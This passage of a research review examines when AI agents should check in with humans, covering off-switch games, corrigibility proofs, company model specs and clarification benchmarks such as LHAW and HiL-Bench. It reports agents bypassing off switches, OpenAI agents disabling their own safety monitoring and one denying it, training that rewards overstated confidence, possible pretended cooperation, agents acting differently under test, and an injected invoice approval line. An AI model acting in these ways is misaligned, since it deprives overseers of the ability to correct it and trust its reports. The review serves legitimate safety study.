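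In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about the goal. They noticed part of the problem, which is that an agent with another source might disable its off switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists three things that deference depends on: the agent's calibration, how informative the person's decisions are, and whether the agent can get the same information elsewhere.

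Defenders reply that an agent which has correctly learned what people want is right to stop deferring, since people would only make themselves worse off by switching it off. They think the danger comes from bad initial beliefs and that learning itself is harmless. They also argue that it may be a very long time before an agent has learned "all it can learn". The critics answer that people want an off switch precisely because they may have given the agent bad initial beliefs.

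The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics and disagree about whether designers can supply good enough initial beliefs. The defenders are clearly right about date formats. An assistant should stop asking once it knows the answer, and if it is wrong, somebody will notice and easily correct it. The critics have the better case on large payments and orders to shut down, because the first sign of a bad belief may be damage that nobody can undo.

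### Confident errors

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when an agent is mistaken about something it takes for granted. The agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a risky option worth 2 points in half of all games and −50 in the other half. A person who knows which value applies tells the agent what to do. A correctly built agent takes this advice. But in 10% of games, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent calculates that the bad outcome is worth +54 points.

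The faulty agent takes the risky option whatever the person tells it, because it calculates that this option is better in both cases. The error and the bad outcome occur together in 5% of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game. No strategy can win more than 2 points, so the person loses overall. The agent is uncertain about which kind of game it is in, as the theory recommends, but it is not uncertain about the part that contains the error.

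Carey then adds an off switch. If the agent decides whether to obey it, the result doesn't improve. If the agent has to obey, the person can order the safe option and then stop any agent that takes the risky one, which earns an average of 0.9 points. The protection fails again if the agent can bypass the switch. Carey concludes that it is safer to depend on one small, carefully verified component than on the accuracy of all the agent's beliefs.

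The assistant that refused December refunds made a similar error. It assigned zero probability to a rule that refunds everything in December, and the rules of probability can't correct that. A possibility's probability after new evidence is proportional to its old probability times how likely it made that evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. The assistant therefore calculated that an answer about a December refund request would be worth nothing, now or later. If that calculation controls both label queries and check-ins, nobody labels the case in training or sees it in use.

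Separate estimators can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose one signal chooses the labels and another triggers check-ins, and each misses 10% of the kinds of mistake the assistant makes. If *p* is that 10% and ρ is the correlation between the two signals' misses, then

share of mistakes that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

| Arrangement | Correlation | Kinds of mistake that both miss |
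|---|---|---|
| One shared signal | 1 | 10% |
| Two signals with related faults | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Two independent signals | 0 | 1% |

Two estimators trained on the same data may share most of their faults. If all the old refund requests date from the summer, neither estimator can learn the December rule. Kaddour and colleagues' coding models mostly made the same wrong forecasts, which suggests that such overlap is common. A second source of information, such as random reviews by the manager, is therefore likely to help more than a second model trained on the same data.

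Milli and colleagues found in simulations that robots whose models left out features people cared about obeyed less than they should have, while robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more. They therefore recommend erring toward a more complex model. With an adequate model, one of their robots should follow almost any first order, so they treat a refusal as a sign that the model is probably missing something. Similarly, if the manager approves a refund that no rule on the assistant's list would allow, the assistant should consider whether its list is wrong before concluding that the manager made a mistake.

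Making the agent doubtful about everything would also make it defer more, but would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents that were more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value, and the loss was steeper when they had more actions to choose from.

### When the agent and the manager know different things

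In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an agent has code that would delete a person's files, but the code works on only one of two versions of the person's operating system. The agent knows which version the code is for, and the person knows which version is installed. All four combinations are equally likely.

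| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version installed | +3 | −5 |
| New version installed | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks "shall I run it?", the person does best to agree only when the new version is installed, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 point. The agent does better if it runs old-version code without asking, because that does little harm when it fails, and asks only about new-version code. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 points. So an agent may do better by sometimes not asking, even if the person never makes a mistake.

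The conflict disappears if the agent can also tell the person which version the code is for. The person can then approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of 2 points. Garber and colleagues proved that when the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person without any loss. They also found cases where a partial improvement, either giving the person more information or giving the agent a limited channel for messages, caused the best agent to defer less.

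The opposite failure can occur when the agent is certain that an action is harmful. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Its basic program has proposed a fast grab from the top shelf, and the layer that controls check-ins can only carry out the proposal or ask about it. The grab is worth 430 points on a sound shelf and −840 on a damaged one. The operator can't see the sensor readings and believes 30% of such shelves are damaged, so to her the grab is worth

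0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 points.

The robot correctly predicts that the operator would approve, and asking carries a 100-point penalty, so it goes ahead and topples the stack. The robot has no uncertainty about the shelf, but checking in would have been valuable if the operator had understood the question as a warning.

A real agent could often refuse the harmful action. But both examples show that when it asks instead, the manager needs to know what the agent has found as well as what it plans to do. Tong's solution also depends on questions being a credible sign of trouble, and the manager has little reason to treat any one question as such a sign if the agent asks about everything.

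### Permission and actions that nobody can undo

An agent can also be sure that an action is useful without having the authority to take it. Suppose the assistant is 99.9% sure that buying £5,000 worth of winter coats would be profitable, and expects to lose £1,000 if it is wrong. The expected loss is £1 and a question costs £2, so under the value-of-information rule it should place the order. But the shop requires the manager's approval for any purchase above £1,000. She is responsible for the money, may have other plans for it, and may doubt the assistant's 99.9% estimate. These reasons to ask her still apply if the assistant becomes more confident that the coats would be profitable.

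Adding a penalty for unauthorised actions to the calculation would require the assistant to estimate the probability that it has permission, and it could be confidently wrong about that too. If the penalty were £100 and the assistant was 99% sure that the instruction "get us ready for winter" covered the coats, it would expect a penalty of £1 and still not ask. A spending limit built into the payment software doesn't depend on the assistant's estimates.

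*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general argument for keeping such rules separate. It proves that, across a broad class of problems, an agent that maximises a single total of rewards can't meet all five of a standard set of conditions for accepting correction. It instead gives the agent several scores in strict order of priority. The agent rules out actions that do badly on the safety scores before it considers how well the remaining ones would do the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for ignoring an order to stop. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also treats how to use limited human oversight as a separate problem, and doesn't rely on the agent being unsure what people want.

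An agent's confidence also doesn't reflect whether its action can be undone. A well-informed agent would consider this when judging how much harm a mistake would do, but a rule such as "ask before deleting customer records" still works when the agent has underestimated that harm or its own chance of error. The rule causes some unnecessary questions. The shop can avoid many of them by making the action reversible, for example by having the assistant archive records for 30 days before they are deleted.

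### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies' published standards for their models combine uncertainty with these other reasons. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The document's example is a model that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The model should also take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If two of the *Model Spec*'s highest-level rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

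The *Model Spec* sets out a chain of command running from OpenAI through developers to users. Text in a web page, document or tool output has no authority unless someone higher in the chain has granted it some. If an invoice contains the line "the manager has approved payment to this new account", the assistant should treat the line as information, not permission, even if it looks genuine. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, adds that the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world, so it doesn't want an agent to stop at every doubt.

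The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 takes a similar approach. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues or making choices that are clear and reversible. Claude should be especially cautious before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. It should also not take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Claude must still estimate what they would prohibit, and it can be unsure of that even when it is sure what the action would do.

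In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs after treating routine instructions as permission. One of them then denied having done so, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

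The two explanations call for different remedies. An agent that follows instructions too eagerly may have no doubt about how to do its task, so a trigger based on that doubt wouldn't make it ask, but a clear rule that any change to monitoring needs approval might. If an agent tends to evade monitoring, its developers can't rely on it to apply the rule, so they need controls it can't change.

### Training an agent to report less doubt

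Every trigger that uses an agent's stated confidence relies on the agent to report its doubt accurately, but training can give the agent a reason to misreport it. Suppose an agent must ask for help whenever it states a confidence below 90%. It has a 70% chance of completing a task alone and a 95% chance with help. Its developer gives it one point for success and subtracts 0.3 points for each check-in, because users dislike interruptions.

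| Reward scheme | States 70% and asks | States 95% and continues alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failure scores 0 | 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Failure scores −1 | 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.60 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |

Under the first scheme, the penalty for asking is too large relative to the penalty for failure. The agent gets more reward by overstating its confidence, so training will tend to push its reported confidence above 90%. Honest reporting gets more reward under the second scheme. The developer can also leave check-ins out of the reward and adjust the threshold after training.

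If the same number also chooses the training labels, overstating it costs the developer the label that might have exposed the problem.

The evidence for this effect is indirect. Rewards that count only right answers tend to make models overconfident, and in Hathidara's experiments training also inflated token probabilities, even though it didn't target them. But a penalty for asking doesn't always suppress useful requests. The agents that Singi and colleagues penalised for calling an expert still planned routes that relied on help, probably because going without it could reduce their reward by more than the penalty.

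These results show that training changes what agents report and how often they ask, but not that an agent can keep an accurate internal estimate of its chance of success while reporting a higher one. To test that, a developer could train two copies of an agent, one with a penalty for check-ins and one without, and compare their stated confidence with their success rates and with probes of their internal activity. If a probe of the penalised copy still predicted its failures but its stated confidence no longer did, the penalty would have taught it to hide its uncertainty.

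Training could also have the opposite effect. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make an agent's acceptance of correction stable, so that small errors correct themselves. It contrasts this with Joe Carlsmith's analysis of whether ordinary training might produce agents that only pretend to cooperate so they can protect their own goals. Carlsmith leaves that question open, and according to *The Veto Variable*, no result yet settles which outcome to expect.

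## How to test whether an agent checks in at the right times

An agent can report its confidence accurately and still ask about the wrong things or ask too late. To test its check-ins, a developer has to look at when the agent asked, what it asked, what it did with the answer, and how the task would have gone otherwise.

### Five kinds of mistake

An agent should check in when the benefit of the answer outweighs the trouble of asking. The assistant could get this wrong in five ways with the Harris payment.

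- It asks a needless question. The invoice number already identifies the supplier, but the assistant asks anyway.
- It misses a question. Nothing identifies the supplier, and the assistant pays the box supplier without asking.
- It asks too late, after sending the money.
- It asks a poor question. "Shall I go ahead with the Harris payment?" doesn't mention that there are two suppliers, so the manager's "yes" doesn't help.
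- It ignores the answer. The manager says "the ribbon supplier" and the assistant pays the box supplier.

A simple count of questions can include some that aren't proper check-ins, so testers need stricter rules about what counts. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of whether assistants remember how their users like to be consulted, doesn't count a question about a missing time or budget as a request for permission. A request for permission has to name a specific action, and the log has to show that the assistant stopped before taking it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) distinguishes between asking for clarification, refusing, putting the task off and producing nothing, so that an agent that crashed doesn't get credit for caution.

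The log is also important for catching questions the agent failed to ask. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that an agent can skip an approval step, and that the step can be missing for the one operation that matters.

### Why accuracy and question counts mislead

Suppose the shop tries four assistants on the same 1,000 payments, 50 of which need a check-in. Each check-in costs £2, each missed one costs £100 on average, and the manager always answers correctly. Accuracy here is the share of payments on which the assistant was right to check in or right not to.

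| Assistant | Needed questions asked | Needless questions | Missed questions | Accuracy | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95.0% | 0% | £5,000 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 5 | 94.0% | 60% | £700 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 40 | 87.0% | 13% | £4,200 |
| D | 27 | 3 | 23 | 97.4% | 68% | £2,360 |

Assistant A never asks, yet it is more accurate than B because most payments don't need a question. B and C each ask 100 questions, but C asks mostly about payments that don't need one, and C costs the shop six times as much as B.

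F1 does better. It combines precision, the share of questions that were needed, with recall, the share of needed questions that the assistant asked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

But F1 takes no account of what each mistake costs, so it puts D ahead of B even though D costs the shop more than three times as much. A score that includes those costs is

total cost = Σ cost of each question + Σ loss that remains on each task.

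The second sum also covers late questions, poor questions and ignored answers, because each fails to prevent some of the loss. To compare results across tests, a developer can calculate the share of avoidable cost that the agent saved. Never asking would cost £5,000 and asking only the 50 needed questions would cost £100, so the avoidable cost is £4,900. B saved £4,300 of that, or 88%, and D saved 54%. An assistant that asked about every payment would have saved 61%, if the manager answered all 1,000 questions carefully.

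Nobody knows exactly how large the penalties should be for missing a question and for asking one, so it makes sense to report the score for a range of both. B beats D whenever the penalty for missing a question is more than about four times the penalty for asking one.

### Running the task with and without the answer

To fill in a table like that, testers have to know which payments the agent needed to ask about. They can find out with a counterfactual test, which rewinds tasks as Zhang, Wan and colleagues did in their study of handovers. From a saved point, the agent continues several times without an answer and several times with the right one. If the answer improves the average result enough to justify asking, the agent needed to check in.

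Testers can give or withhold an answer whether or not the agent asked for it. Giving an answer it didn't request shows whether it missed a useful question, and withholding one it did request shows whether it needed to ask. Repeating the test at later points shows how much value the answer loses with delay.

Detecting rare mistakes takes many repeats. If an assistant picks the wrong supplier in 5% of continuations, there is a 36% chance that 20 continuations will contain no mistake, and its question will look unnecessary.

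Testers can also change one fact about a task and keep the rest the same. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* does this with 69 families of tasks that involve running computer systems. It varies how clear the instruction is, how clearly the instruction identifies the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Signs of greater possible damage had only a weak effect on the agents' behaviour, whereas an agent that followed the value-of-information rule would ask more often as the possible damage grew.

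### Removing details from complete tasks

Counterfactual tests are easier when testers know exactly what is missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from complete tasks that agents could already make good progress on. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks, covering office work in a simulated company, code repair and software tool use.

1. A language model splits the instruction into separate details. It sorts them into goals (what to produce), constraints (rules and limits), inputs (which data or files to use) and context.
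2. It scores how much the task depends on each detail and how easily an agent could guess it. A detail's priority is its importance × (1 − how guessable it is).
3. The system deletes one or two details.
4. Agents attempt the shortened task several times. If they always fail, the detail is critical. If they always reach the same successful result, it is benign. If some attempts succeed and the results vary, the task is divergent.

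The attempts also help catch deletions that leave a different but complete task. For example, deleting the age range from "Find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which an agent can complete without asking anything.

The final set has 285 tasks. Asking about a benign detail is usually needless, and failing to ask about a critical one is a mistake, so the labels can fill the "needed" column in a table of errors. But the labels depend on the agents that made the attempts, and some critical details would be benign for an agent that guessed better. Replacing a detail with vague words such as "the file" could be harder for agents than deleting it, because they often made a confident wrong guess instead of noticing that something was missing.

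Pu and colleagues then let agents ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that knew the deleted details. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from solving 39% of them to 71%, and GPT-5.2 from 42% to 74%. Both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked far more questions. Pu and colleagues divided each gain by the number of questions asked. Sonnet asked 186 questions in 300 runs and gained 0.17 points per question, compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.2.

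Gain per question favours agents that rarely ask. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question (0.24) because it asked in only 18% of runs. It gained 4.8 points in total, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.1.

An average can also hide how little the last few questions contribute. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet different descriptions of the user and measured its partial progress on the tool-use tasks.

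| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The average gain per question was 0.13 in both of the first two rows. But the 62 extra questions in the second row added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. These differences are more useful than the averages to a developer deciding how often an agent should ask. The descriptions changed only what the agent believed, since the simulated user never became busy. Pu and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't quantify the burden of interruptions.

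Small gains in these results may be due to chance. On the code tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 7 points higher on partial progress when it was allowed to ask questions, even though it asked none.

A language model also classified the agents' mistakes in asking. It found badly constructed questions in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained a question, and the most common fault across models was combining several questions into one. GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38% of those runs and misread the reply in 30%. Gemini 3 Flash did each of these in only 8%, but it asked too little in 31%. Question counts are also unreliable because an agent can halve its count by combining questions.

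### How long an answer stays useful

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these tasks to measure how much delay hurts. They turned off the agents' ability to ask and supplied the missing detail themselves, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the length of a run in which the agent had every detail from the start. They ran each version three times on up to four models, about 6,000 runs in total.

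The table gives the share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks | Missing detail | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use | Input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair | Goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair | Input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
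| Code repair | Constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early helped almost as much as knowing it from the start, but most of that benefit was gone by the 30% mark. Agents that learned the goal then solved 50% of the tasks. Information about inputs helped less at the start, and its benefit declined more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it themselves by exploring. Supplying constraints made no difference on the tool-use tasks that lacked them, but agents rarely solved those tasks even with complete instructions. The office tasks were also too hard to show a clear effect of timing, and too few tasks had missing context to draw conclusions about it.

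Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a limit:

value of an answer at time *t* ≤ its value at the start × (1 − share of the work already committed).

If the assistant is preparing a sales report and 60% of the work depends on which quarter the manager meant, a late answer can recover at most 40% of its original value. This limit assumes that an agent can't undo committed work. Agents can often rewrite code, which may be why late answers still helped with code repair. In the code-repair results, even an answer given 90% of the way through the task was clearly better than none, although according to the paper's summary, an answer in the second half is worse than none.

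Delay also wasted work. When the agent sent its message 90% of the way through an office task, 22% of the steps it had already taken were ones it would have skipped with full instructions, compared with none when it sent the message 10% of the way through. The agent may still have learned something useful from some of those steps.

These figures measure the value of an answer, not an agent's skill at asking for it. They also count the best of three attempts. An agent that succeeds on 40% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks, but the shop can't send a payment three times and keep the best result.

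Gulati and colleagues ran 300 office sessions with the question tool turned on to see when agents ask unprompted. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the tool-use results apply to office work, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked too late for questions about goals.

### Gaps that appear during the work

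In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues tested whether agents notice gaps partway through a task. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks. A gap could be a missing value, an ambiguous request or a contradiction that the agent couldn't resolve by guessing or looking up the answer. The agent could notice many of them only after starting the task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the written instructions alone.

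Questions were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that find a gap) and recall (the share of gaps found). An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four out of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its F1 is 14.5%. The results for database tasks are from April 2026 and again count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | F1 |
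|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

On the coding tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask. The GPT models usually acted on wrong assumptions without detecting that information was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes detected this and carried on anyway. In 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment problems, it had identified in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted its work. Better uncertainty estimates wouldn't fix that, because the agent had already identified the problem.

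Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77% and Grok 4.7 with 76%. GPT-6 Astra had 65% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59%. These appear to be shares of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Part of the improvement may come from changes in how Scale Labs runs the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 has 24% in the page's commentary and 38% in its ranking.

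The leading models score near 80%, but they may still miss about one gap in five. Solving a database task requires closing about four gaps. If a model has an independent 61% chance of finding each gap, it finds all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39%. By the same calculation, a model that finds 80% of gaps would solve 79% of tasks. The calculation is rough, and would have given less than 1% for GPT-5.4, which solved 17%.

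In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used one part of a system to spot missing details and another to write code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of a set of incomplete coding tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. *CONTRA* (2026) later tested their method with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, and a limit of five questions. It reports that the method often missed necessary questions, and that searching widely for possible questions and then filtering them gave a higher F1 with all four models.

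### What happens in real use

Usage records show how often agents and people stop the work, but not whether they were right to. According to Anthropic, people with about ten sessions of experience interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it run without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, twice the rate of new users. Anthropic thinks they are switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which is the closest these records come to counting the times the agent should have asked a question but didn't.

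Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it was writing. Users also corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the agent stopped so much less often than in Anthropic's data. The two groups studied different users at different times and may have classified stops differently, so neither study provides a safe baseline for other agents.

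A representative sample of real work would also contain few irreversible actions, which are the cases that matter most. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its agents' actions through its API are irreversible. A test of check-ins should therefore include extra irreversible actions and weight the results to match how often such actions occur in real use.

### Users who never tire, and agents that notice the test

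Simulated users make these experiments cheap and repeatable, but they are more patient than people. In HiL-Bench, a language model answers questions that target a known gap and replies "irrelevant question" to all others. *ClarEval* (2026) uses fixed scripts in its longer conversations. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the client, the supervisor and the judge, so a single misunderstanding could affect all three roles.

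A manager's fatigue can change which assistant does better in a test. Suppose all 1,000 payments in the earlier table arrive in one day, and the manager's chance of correcting a mistake starts at 95% and falls by half a percentage point with each question, as in the approval-fatigue example. Assistant B asks 100 questions, so the chance falls to 45% and the total cost rises from £700 to about £3,200. Assistant D asks only 30, so the chance falls to 80% and the cost rises from £2,360 to £2,900, which makes D the better assistant. Testers could include fatigue by making a simulated user slower and less accurate as questions accumulate, using rates measured in people. They could also make the simulated user unavailable at times, as Wang and colleagues did in their model of several agents sharing one manager.

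An agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Gulati and colleagues told their agents that an automatic grader would check the output and that "This task may be missing critical information." The HiL-Bench instructions also tell agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when stuck. A manager's ordinary request contains no such hints. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so an agent that recognised the benchmark could infer that it needed to ask something.

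Testers can check whether an agent asks more questions when it is being tested by giving it the same incomplete task in two forms, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like ordinary work. If it asks more often in the exam, its score will overstate how often it asks in use. Mixing in complete tasks would stop it from assuming that something is always missing. Tasks taken from real sessions should also be harder to recognise as tests. Baumann and colleagues report that two later benchmarks were built from their data.

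### An experiment that would test sharing directly

None of these tests shows whether the signal that triggers check-ins should also choose training labels. To find out, researchers could try two signals in each role and compare all four combinations. One signal could be expected loss, and the other how much an ensemble's models disagree about the best action. The figures in this table are invented costs per 1,000 tasks.

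| | Check in on expected loss | Check in on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose labels by expected loss | £900 (shared) | £1,300 |
| Choose labels by disagreement | £700 | £1,100 (shared) |

The experiment would go as follows.

1. Start with identical agents and give each 500 new labels, chosen by one signal or the other.
2. Stop training and recalculate both signals for each agent, because the labels have changed them.
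3. Test each agent with both triggers, allowing the same number of check-ins each time, such as the 2% of tasks with the highest signal. A fixed number prevents a signal from losing just because of a badly set threshold.
4. Measure total cost on familiar tasks, then on shifted ones, such as new products or a changed refund policy.
5. Repeat from several random starting points, and include random labels and random check-ins for comparison.

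The agents shouldn't learn from the answers to their check-ins during the test, or some would receive extra labels. Since check-ins then don't change the agent, researchers can fill all four cells by training only two agents from each starting point.

In the invented results, choosing labels by disagreement saves £200 with either trigger, and using expected loss to trigger check-ins saves £400 with either set of labels. The cheapest combination uses a different signal for each, so using one signal for both costs the shop at least £200 more. But the two choices may affect each other. If choosing labels by disagreement made the agent's estimates of expected loss less reliable, the cost of that combination could rise from £700 to £1,000, and using expected loss for both would be cheapest. Chen, Yoon and colleagues saw a related effect in *ASPEST*, where the rule for choosing labels changed how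 overconfident the classifier became.

The earlier results on matching measures to decisions suggest that separate signals would do better on familiar tasks. The outcome on shifted tasks is harder to predict, because an agent can be confidently wrong about them, and disagreement may then give a better warning. The experiment would need about 1,300 tasks in each cell to reliably detect a difference between 70% and 75% success, or fewer if every cell uses the same tasks.

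No published study appears to have run all four combinations. Hoque and colleagues compared several triggers for robots, but each robot used the same trigger in training and in deployment, so they tested only the combinations where the two match. *ASPEST* compared ways of choosing which cases to label, but for classifiers rather than agents that act. Most work on language-model agents changes only the trigger. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports better clarification when an agent estimates its confidence in an action separately from its uncertainty about the request. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards agents in training for questions that reduce uncertainty. This connects training with asking, but it doesn't use uncertainty to decide which cases people label.

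Trinh and colleagues come closest to testing shifted tasks, which differ from those used in training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, adding 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. By those rewards alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. A further reward depended on the share of gaps found. Training on database tasks improved the model's questions on coding tasks, and vice versa. But they didn't compare ways of choosing the training tasks. They also used only 30 test tasks in each domain, so a single task changes the success rate by more than three percentage points.
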